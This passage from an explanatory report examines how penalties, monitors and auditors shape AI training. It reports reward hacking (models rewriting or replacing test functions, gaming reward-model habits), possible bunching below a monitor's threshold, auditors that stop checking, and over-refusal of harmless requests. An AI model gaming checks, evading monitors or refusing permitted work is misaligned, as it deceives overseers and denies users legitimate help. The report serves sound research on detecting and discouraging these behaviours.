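A developer with a limited budget might prefer to check suspicious responses instead of random ones. Wang and colleagues tried this by checking a response whenever the Qwen reward model, which supplied the reward, scored it higher than the Llama reward model did by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that it would select 5% of the original model's responses.

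These targeted checks achieved a win rate of 0.731, the highest of any method that checked only some responses. But the two reward models disagreed more often as training changed the model, so the rule ended up checking 8.2% of responses. Random checking improved the win rate by about as much per check, and the number of checks was predictable.

A fixed threshold also gives the model an incentive to stay just on the lenient side of it, as Japan's weight classes did for car manufacturers. Wang and colleagues looked for this bunching with Ito and Sallee's method, fitting a curve to the number of responses at each level of disagreement between the reward models.

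| | Excess responses just below the threshold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted checks | 3.7% | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| Random checks | 0.1% | −1.1% to 1.3% |
| Difference | 3.6% | −0.2% to 7.6% |

The result is suggestive, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the excess may be due to chance. Any bunching was also far smaller than among Japanese cars. Wang and colleagues note that the share of responses checked went up, so the model did not avoid checks on a large scale.

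The trained models and their reward models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. A more capable model might find a threshold faster or exploit it more fully, but the experiments cannot show whether it would. Penalizing a model for what a monitor reads can also teach it to hide its misconduct from that monitor.

### An auditor with its own incentives

Wang and colleagues chose how many random checks to make in their experiment, and they did not change the number when the model behaved better. A company may instead leave that decision to a second AI model that has learned, through its own rewards, when a check is worthwhile. Stronger penalties can then have an unexpected effect.

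Agarwal and colleagues analyze a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check them. The solver gets some extra benefit from a bad answer, such as the reward for sounding convincing. If the auditor checks a bad answer, the solver receives a lower reward than it would for a good or unchecked one. The solver's side of the game comes down to

gain from a bad answer = extra benefit − (chance of a check × penalty)

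The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, loses points for flagging a good one, and pays a cost for every check:

gain from one more check = (share of bad answers × reward for a catch) − (share of good answers × cost of a false alarm) − cost of the check

The game is in balance when both gains are zero. If the first were positive, the solver would give more bad answers, and if the second were positive, the auditor would check more. Solving the two equations gives

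chance of a check = extra benefit / penalty

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The penalty on the solver does not appear in the second equation. The next table shows the result for an extra benefit of 1, a false-alarm cost of 2 and a checking cost of 1.

| | Starting point | Larger penalty on the solver | Larger reward for the auditor |
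|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a bad answer | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Auditor's reward for a catch | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Answers the auditor checks | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Good answers | 70% | 70% | 85% |

When the penalty is five times as large, the auditor checks one-fifth as many answers and the share of good answers stays the same. A larger penalty would improve behavior at first, but the auditor would then find fewer bad answers and check less until cheating was worthwhile again. Rewarding the auditor more for each bad answer it catches raises the share of good answers because the auditor keeps checking even when bad answers are less common.

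This result depends on the auditor being free to audit less. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority, such as a benefits agency checking applicants' savings, that announces its audit probabilities in advance and keeps to them. In this model, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the authority, even if applicants respond in the way that is worst for it. A developer who fixes the share of runs to check is in the same position, while one who trains an auditor to decide for itself may be closer to the model of Agarwal and colleagues.

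Behavior may also never settle at the balance point. The auditor can stop checking while answers are good, the solver can then start giving bad answers, and the auditor can start checking again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the rewards during training to keep the solver honest without constant checks.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to make it fail or raised no objection. The researchers gave each outcome a value, including 1 for a correct program that the auditor did not object to, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for a task that the solver declined and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor missed.

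Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver learned first and then the auditor, under the same set of rewards. A controller then measured the average value on new tasks and chose the next round's rewards from eight options. It favored options that had recently done well but kept trying those it had less information about.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses to new tasks, including those that declined the task |
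|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, simple right-or-wrong version | 60.8% |
| Fixed rewards, more detailed version | 59.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

In the run with detailed fixed rewards, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little reason to look for mistakes, as their theory predicts. This is probably not the whole explanation, because more than half the solver's programs for new tasks were still wrong. The auditor may also have been poor at writing tests that exposed the errors, which would have made staying silent its safest choice. The main comparisons did not change the solver's penalty alone, so they do not directly test whether a larger penalty leads to fewer checks.

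Much of the improvement under changing rewards came from the solver declining tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt those tasks, 86% of its programs were wrong, compared with 58% when they forced it to attempt every task. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver submitted wrong programs for 57%, compared with 84% under the simple fixed rewards. But it also solved fewer problems in total and had a lower average value, because it declined so many. The researchers trained each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

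### Reviewing some of what the auditor passes

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to keep checks going if the auditor never objects, although they did not use it in their experiments. The auditor reads every answer and sends the ones it suspects to a more reliable but expensive judge, such as a person. The developer also sends the judge a random sample of the other answers, chosen only after the solver and auditor have finished. If the judge finds a bad answer in this sample, both models lose points, so the auditor can't avoid penalties by never objecting.

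The random sample also provides the probability needed for Becker's rule. Suppose the coding agent completes 1,000 runs and the auditor flags 100, of which the judge confirms 80 as test editing. The developer also sends the judge a random 45 (5%) of the other 900 runs, and the judge finds 3 more cases. The judge saw only 1 in 20 of those 900 runs, so the auditor probably missed about 60 cases. That means the agent edited the tests in about 140 runs, and the auditor and judge together caught 83 of them, or 59%. The penalty for a test edit should be 10 / 0.59, or about 17.

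If the auditor stopped flagging anything, the chance of being caught would fall to 5%, and the penalty would have to rise to 200. The developer would do better to repair the auditor or review more runs, because penalties that large and rare make training unreliable.

An estimate from three cases is rough. If the sample had contained one case, the estimated chance of being caught would have been 81% and the penalty about 12. With six cases, the figures would have been 43% and about 23. Reviewing 20% of the unflagged runs instead of 5% would roughly halve this uncertainty and make reviewers more likely to catch edits the auditor misses.

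## Limiting the loss of good work

Detectors miss some harmful acts and flag some harmless ones. A developer who raises the penalty to make up for the missed acts also raises it for honest work that the detector flags by mistake. A model can often avoid this larger penalty by doing less, such as by giving up on a task, refusing a question or leaving out useful detail.

### What a false alarm costs

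Suppose the coding agent's detector catches half of all test edits. Each edit does 10 units of harm, so Becker's rule sets the penalty at 10 / 0.5 = 20. If the detector also flags 2% of honest runs, honest work loses 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points per task on average, out of the single point it earns for passing the tests. In general,

average charge on honest work = harm × false-alarm rate / detection rate

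The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% and lets the detector get worse at spotting test edits.

| Test edits the detector catches | Penalty | Average charge on an honest run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 50 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 200 | 4.0 |

When the detector catches only 20% of edits, the charge cancels the whole reward for honest work, which then scores no better than giving up. The effect on behavior also depends on the KL penalty. With its weight β at 5, as in the earlier examples, the agent does six honest runs for each one it abandons without a charge. A charge of 0.4 would lower that ratio to about 5.5, and a charge of 4 to 2.7.

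The average penalty on honest work depends on how well the detector separates honest runs from rigged ones, not on how many runs the developer checks. If the developer checks half as many, the penalty for each flagged run has to double, but false alarms become half as common, so the average stays at 0.4.

Many detectors produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to count as a violation. Suppose a high threshold catches 30% of prohibited edits and flags 0.5% of honest runs, while a low one catches 80% and flags 8%. To make the average penalty for a prohibited edit 10, the penalty per flag must be about 33 at the high threshold and 12.5 at the low one. The average penalty on an honest run is then 0.17 at the high threshold and 1 at the low one. The low threshold catches far more cheating but penalizes honest work six times as much on average. The high threshold makes training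 less reliable because its penalties are large and rare.

An average can also hide which honest runs are falsely flagged. Suppose one honest run in ten improves the test file, and every false alarm comes from those runs. The detector then flags 20% of them, for an average penalty of 4 points per run, while other honest runs are not penalized. The agent would probably learn to leave the test file alone, and its score would barely reflect the lost improvements.

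### When a model should answer

A model that answers questions can avoid a penalty for mistakes by staying silent. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, then

expected reward for answering = p − c × (1 − p)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0, a model gains by answering only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model that is right 80% of the time gains an average of 0.2 points per answer with a penalty of 3 but loses 1 point per answer with a penalty of 9, so the larger penalty leads it to stop answering.

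Whether that silence is a loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer harms the user three times as much as a right one helps. Of 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40, an 80% chance on another 40 and a 40% chance on the last 20.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 78 | 22 | 12 |
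| 3 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 32 |

Setting the penalty equal to the harm gives the best result, as Pigou's rule predicts. A developer who counted only wrong answers would prefer the penalty of 9, which cuts them from 10 to 2, and would not notice the loss of 32 right answers.

Most tests of language models make the opposite mistake and set the penalty for wrong answers at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates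 in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues attribute a model's falsehoods only partly to grading. In their explanation, falsehoods start when the model first learns from a large body of text, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least a fifth of birthdays. A later penalty could teach the model not to guess those dates, but could not teach it the correct ones.

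"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that every test question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer lose t / (1 − t) points. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, this penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If tests don't state their thresholds, no single level of caution works best on all of them. Ideally the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but the paper calls this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Matching the penalty to the harm should be easier for a developer training a model for one product.

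A model may follow a stated confidence threshold only roughly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when free to abstain, answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the instructions named a threshold, the model underweighted its own confidence, which made it somewhat too cautious. Its confidence had to rise by about 15 percentage points to offset a 10-point rise in the threshold.

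Training does not depend on such an instruction, because the algorithm responds to how often the model's answers are right. But the model still needs some internal sign of which answers are doubtful. Without one, a penalty of 9 would push a model that is right 80% of the time to stop answering altogether.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that block them. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested how 19 models responded to 141 requests for help designing and analyzing proteins on a computer. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of task for different proteins: a human protein with no known security risk, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from a tightly controlled organism.

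The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a high rate did not mean good judgment. To measure judgment, Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its rate on the riskiest ones, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

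This score counts refusing the riskiest requests as correct, which is debatable because those requests also described legitimate research. On a separate set of 15 requests with plainly harmful aims, all four Claude models refused every time, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once in 75 attempts. The Claude refusals seem to have come mostly from a filter on the service rather than from the models themselves, so they are better evidence about the harm done by false alarms than about the effects of a penalty in training.

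A refusal does more damage when an AI system works through many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of a mistaken refusal, only about 60% of jobs will finish.

Anthropic accepted many mistaken refusals when it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. A smaller AI system (a classifier) detected these questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model.

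Averaged over all users, the loss looked small. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In other areas, Anthropic found that the model very rarely refused harmless requests. A biologist could therefore have seen far more refusals than a novelist using the same model.

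Anthropic justified blocking so much by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Suppose a helpful answer is worth 1 unit and one case of misuse does a million units of harm. Blocking a group of questions is worthwhile if more than about one in a million would lead to misuse, even though nearly all the blocked users are harmless. The company said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. But users can leave. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

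### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, drawn from one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while those in SafeChain reasoned at length. They then measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science problems and the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

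| Version of the model | Average accuracy on reasoning problems | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain removed fewer harmful answers but also reduced accuracy less. It lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with about 2 for DirectRefusal.

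The loss also varied between models. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. A DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain, whose responses came from a related DeepSeek model, lost just 1 point on a set of science questions, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same questions, and its harmful answers did not decrease.

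These results come from training a model to imitate examples, without rewards or penalties. The examples included no reasoning problems, so nothing in that stage of training protected the model's reasoning, and the loss was probably larger than it would be with a more balanced mixture. The "harmful" category also included some mild cases, such as a question about a Spanish swear word.

Later methods try to protect reasoning during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two. One freezes the weights most important for reasoning, and the other uses examples chosen to activate safety knowledge the model already has. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples with several rewards that a program can check. Moderately difficult examples are more likely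 to produce the mixed scores that GRPO-style training needs.

These methods have reduced the loss, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a slight decline in general ability usually remained. In an earlier comparison it cites, the best method was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

DeepSeek found a similarly small loss in performance when it added a reward for something other than safety. During reinforcement learning, its model tended to mix languages in its written reasoning, so the company rewarded it for keeping to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the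 output easier to read. The reward might not be worth that loss for an agent whose reasoning nobody reads.

### The penalty on hospital readmissions

A US program that penalizes hospitals raises the same question of whether a penalty reduces bad work or just discourages work. In 2010, the government announced that Medicare, its health insurance for older people, would cut payments to hospitals where too many patients were readmitted within 30 days. The cuts began in October 2012 and initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission can be a sign of poor care, but some patients need to come back, so a hospital can lower its rate either by improving care or by turning away people who need treatment.

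Hospitals can also use observation stays. The patient may occupy the same ward and see the same staff, but the hospital bills the visit as outpatient care, and it doesn't count as a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospital stays and calculated the change in readmissions with and without counting observation stays.

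| Change in 30-day readmission rate, from before the program to after the cuts began | Penalized conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points | −0.35 points |
| Observation stays included | −0.66 points | −0.76 points | +0.10 points |

Observation stays accounted for more than half of the apparent fall. Once Sabbatini and colleagues included them, readmissions for the penalized conditions fell no faster than those for other conditions, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

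This does not prove that hospitals used observation stays to escape the penalty. Other Medicare rules also discouraged short inpatient stays in those years, and observation stays grew from 14% to 21% of hospital stays for conditions that carried no penalty, but only from 2.3% to 4.4% for penalized conditions. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays* cites some earlier researchers who concluded that the increase was too small to explain the fall in readmissions. Those researchers generally counted observation stays only when a patient returned, whereas Sabbatini and colleagues also counted them as first visits.

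Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives to avoid the penalty and reached a more favorable conclusion. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and about half of that effect came from better care. Deaths from heart attacks also fell.

Researchers also disagree about whether the program increased deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) found that more heart failure and pneumonia patients died within 30 days of leaving the hospital. NEJM Journal Watch puts the increase after the program was announced at 0.22%, or about one extra death for every 450 patients. But MDedge notes that the study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission. That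 measure includes deaths in the hospital, so part of the increase after discharge could have come from patients who died at home instead of in the hospital.

Another study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, found no sign that the program increased deaths. Deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before 2010, and the trend did not change when the government announced the program or began the cuts. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether deaths rose faster than they would have anyway.

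Comparing groups of patients makes a simple link between fewer readmissions and more deaths less likely. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that heart failure readmissions fell twice as much among Black patients as among white patients at the same hospitals. If denying patients a second stay had caused the deaths, the death rate among Black patients should have risen more. Instead, it was stable while the rate among white patients rose.

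The evidence that the penalty improved hospital care is therefore mixed, and the evidence that it caused patient deaths is weaker than the first reports suggested. The official readmission rate could not resolve either question because it excluded both observation stays and deaths.

### Better detectors and graded penalties

A better detector reduces the loss of good work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Axios reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity questions. The new classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

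If the coding agent's developer cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.3%, the charge on honest work would fall from 0.4 to 0.06. If the new detector caught only 40% of test edits instead of 50%, the penalty would rise to 25, but the charge would still be less than 0.08.

A reviewer who reads each flagged run before the developer deducts points can have a similar effect. Suppose the reviewer clears nine false alarms in ten but mistakenly clears one real edit in ten. The detection rate drops to 45%, so the penalty rises to about 22, but the average deduction from honest work falls to 0.04. Reviewing every flagged run is practical when the detector flags few of them.

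Developers may need to keep revising their detectors as models improve. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

OpenAI changed the reward instead. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this failing. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for setting off a fireworks material when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

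The new method, called safe completion, rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, and the safety score falls gradually as violations become more serious. Suppose a complete answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favors the overview.

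Multiplying the scores also limits how much reward an answer can lose to a false alarm. If the grader mistakenly gives a harmless answer 0.8 for safety, the answer loses a fifth of its reward, and no error can push the reward below zero. But because of this limit, the developer cannot raise the penalty to make up for violations the grader misses. If the grader gave the complete answer a safety score of 0 only 30% of the time and 1 otherwise, the answer's average reward would be 0.7, and training would favor it over the overview. The method therefore needs a grader that rarely misses serious violations.

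Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions but differed from o3 in other ways too. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety rules, judged the answers to 2,000 real requests on topics related to illegal behavior.

| Model | Answers judged safe | More helpful of the pair |
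|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

On 620 requests related to biological weapons, the two controlled versions scored about equally for safety in automated grading, but the safe-completion version scored half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these requests as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

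OpenAI evaluated its own method, and some of the automated results favor it by design. The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, but a bare refusal received the lowest mark on the scale, so any refusal with useful advice would score higher. The controlled version also became slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. The human ratings are stronger evidence because reviewers judged for themselves what was safe and helpful.

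### Credit for partial and honest answers

A developer can also give credit for admitting uncertainty. If "I don't know" earns a points, the model should answer only when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a credit of 0.75 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with no credit. The two schemes rank the model's choices identically, but the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 point in the first and 4 in the second. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the credit would therefore change the model's behavior less.

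*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards for abstaining on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Too large a reward would cause the same problem as too large a penalty. If the reward were 0.9, a model that is right 80% of the time would score higher by abstaining.

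For the coding agent, the corresponding credit would go to an honest report that the program doesn't work. Suppose the developer gives 1 point for solving a task, 0.2 points for giving up, and nothing for a failed attempt. An agent with a 10% chance of success would then average more points by quitting at once (0.2) than by trying (0.1). The developer can avoid this by also giving 0.2 points for a failed attempt, as long as the agent reports the failure. Trying is then worth an average of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 points, compared with 0.2 for quitting. The developer could give more than 0.2 points for a partial solution that passes some of the hidden tests, so that the agent has a reason to keep working on a task it cannot finish.

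## What happened when reward hacking was penalized in training

Penalizing reward hacking in training often reduced the penalized behavior. How often honest work earned a reward largely determined what the models did instead, and in some experiments another remedy worked better than a penalty. The experiments below, from late 2025 and 2026, compared penalties with other ways of training the same model and measured the quality of the model's work separately from its reward.

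### Adding penalties as new habits appear

Baldo and colleagues call their method of penalizing listed bad habits Dynalize. With the deductions written out, a response y to a prompt x earns

reward(x, y) = reward model's score − λ × [h₁(x, y) + h₂(x, y) + …]

Each h is 1 if the judge model finds that habit and 0 if it does not, and λ is the half-point deduction.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, was trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to counseling patients and writing short stories. The model that proposed new habits read 32 recent responses at a time, labeled to show which ones the reward model favored. It could add a habit to the list only if it found examples in responses to at least two prompts. A habit was removed once the judge stopped finding it.

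Two benchmarks not used in training measured the results. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

| | Counseling, reward model alone | Counseling, with penalties | Stories, reward model alone | Stories, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
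| Best benchmark score at any step | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |

Training on the reward model alone raised the model's rewards but made its work worse. By the end of training, almost every story it wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Stopping training early would have given some of the benefit without penalties. Counseling quality under the reward model alone peaked at 3.69 before it fell, and stopping at that peak would have given two-thirds of the penalties' final advantage. For stories, it would have given 60%. But a developer would need an outside benchmark to know when to stop, and the penalized models still reached higher peaks.

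Baldo and colleagues also counted the listed habits in new counseling replies. The model trained on the reward model alone averaged more than four per reply, and the penalized model averaged fewer than two. The comparison partly favors the penalized model because the list came from its own training run, the training deducted points for exactly those habits, and the same judge did the counting. The count would also miss any new habit that wasn't on the list.

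The benchmark scores are therefore stronger evidence, although MindEval overlaps with the list too. One of its five scales rates whether replies sound natural or formulaic, and that scale accounted for about half of the total gain. The other four scales rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmark, but the advantage was at least as large when two other models scored the same conversations. The main comparison used one run of each kind per task, so chance may explain some of the difference.

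Some habits seem to have come back in a slightly different form. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or why a technique works, and they were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The model may have moved from one version of the habit to the next, or the list may have described one habit several times despite a check for duplicates. In the second case, a single long explanation could be penalized by up to 2.5 points instead of 0.5.

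### Repairing the reward model

A developer who knows which habits a reward model favors could try to correct the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counseling run. Each comparison paired a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so comparisons.

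The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on average (78.6% against 78.5%), and it was just as easy to exploit. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits that appeared this time were different from the first set. Adding penalties again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

Fixing the known weaknesses therefore moved the hacking to others, much as Wang and Huang's proof about unevaluated qualities would suggest. Baldo and colleagues take this as a reason to keep looking for hacks throughout training. They tried only one round of fixes, so the result does not show whether more rounds would eventually leave little to exploit.

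Dynalize also cannot act until a habit has appeared in several responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find weaknesses earlier by training one model to search for responses that exploit a fixed reward model and a second to recognize those responses.

### A hack learned from another model's examples

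Some reward hacks come from the data a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles in which a model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The model returns a solution file and a test file, and it can cheat by changing the test to accept anything. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the researchers always knew which passing solutions were correct.

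Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it was trained directly on the puzzles with reinforcement learning. A fresh copy was first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. These were all the solutions that had passed the tests, including about 1.2% that had passed by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, this copy cheated more than 96% of the time.

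Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies. One was a flat penalty p:

- an honest pass earned 1
- a rigged pass earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75
- a failure earned 0

Two other remedies changed the prompt. One forbade cheating, and the other, inoculation prompting, requested the hack during training and dropped the request afterwards. The last remedy was to remove the cheating solutions before training the model to imitate the rest.

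| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | below 20% | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Flat penalties | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed beforehand | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

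Larger penalties suppressed cheating more than smaller ones, but even the largest, p = 0.75, left a rigged pass with a reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for a failure. If two of the model's eight attempts at a puzzle are honest passes and six are rigged, the honest ones have an advantage of +0.56 and the rigged ones −0.19, so training discourages cheating. If four are rigged and four fail, the rigged ones have an advantage of +0.125, so training still encourages cheating. The penalties probably worked because the model could solve most of the puzzles.

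Cheating was also unusually easy to detect. Passing a puzzle dishonestly required changing a file in a forbidden way, so a simple comparison of files would catch every cheat. A penalty that relied on a fallible judge might have worked less well.

Removing the bad examples worked because the model had learned the habit from them, but it could not have helped with a hack that a model finds on its own. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without imitating any examples, and did so about 60% of the time. It changed the target to a number it could reach, while the larger model rewrote the test.

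Partly cleaning the training data had mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. All three models took longest to start cheating when only 5% of the examples showed it. Two of them also had their lowest final cheating rate at 5%, but the third ended near 80% at every level.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged attempts

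When a detector flags an attempt, the developer can penalize it or discard it so that it has no influence on training. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares the two approaches by training Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code in the right format. The prompt included the name of the function that ran the tests, but not the fact that the model could replace that function with its own.

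Before training, the model replaced or tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps without any remedy, it cheated on about 79% of new problems. With a perfect detector, a penalty of 3 points kept cheating at about zero, and discarding flagged attempts kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these two remedies solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

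Discarding hacks probably worked less well than penalizing them because it removed only complete hacks. Attempts that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function counted as correct, so they stayed in training and earned the full reward, and replacing the function slowly became more common. A penalty also discouraged hacks directly, rather than only removing the reward for them.

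With less accurate detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged attempts and in one that penalized them. But discarding did less damage to honest work. With equally accurate detectors, models solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems when flagged attempts were discarded than when they were penalized. Discarding an honest attempt that had been wrongly flagged removed its influence on training but did not count against it.

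Discarding too many attempts caused a different failure. In one run, the detector threw out more than half of them. Hardly any successful attempts remained except the few cheats it had missed, so those cheats had a large influence on each update and cheating became the dominant behavior.

Another run failed because the penalty was too small. The researchers simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time. A cheat that it caught earned only the half point for format, and one that it missed earned 3.5 points, so

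expected reward for cheating = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

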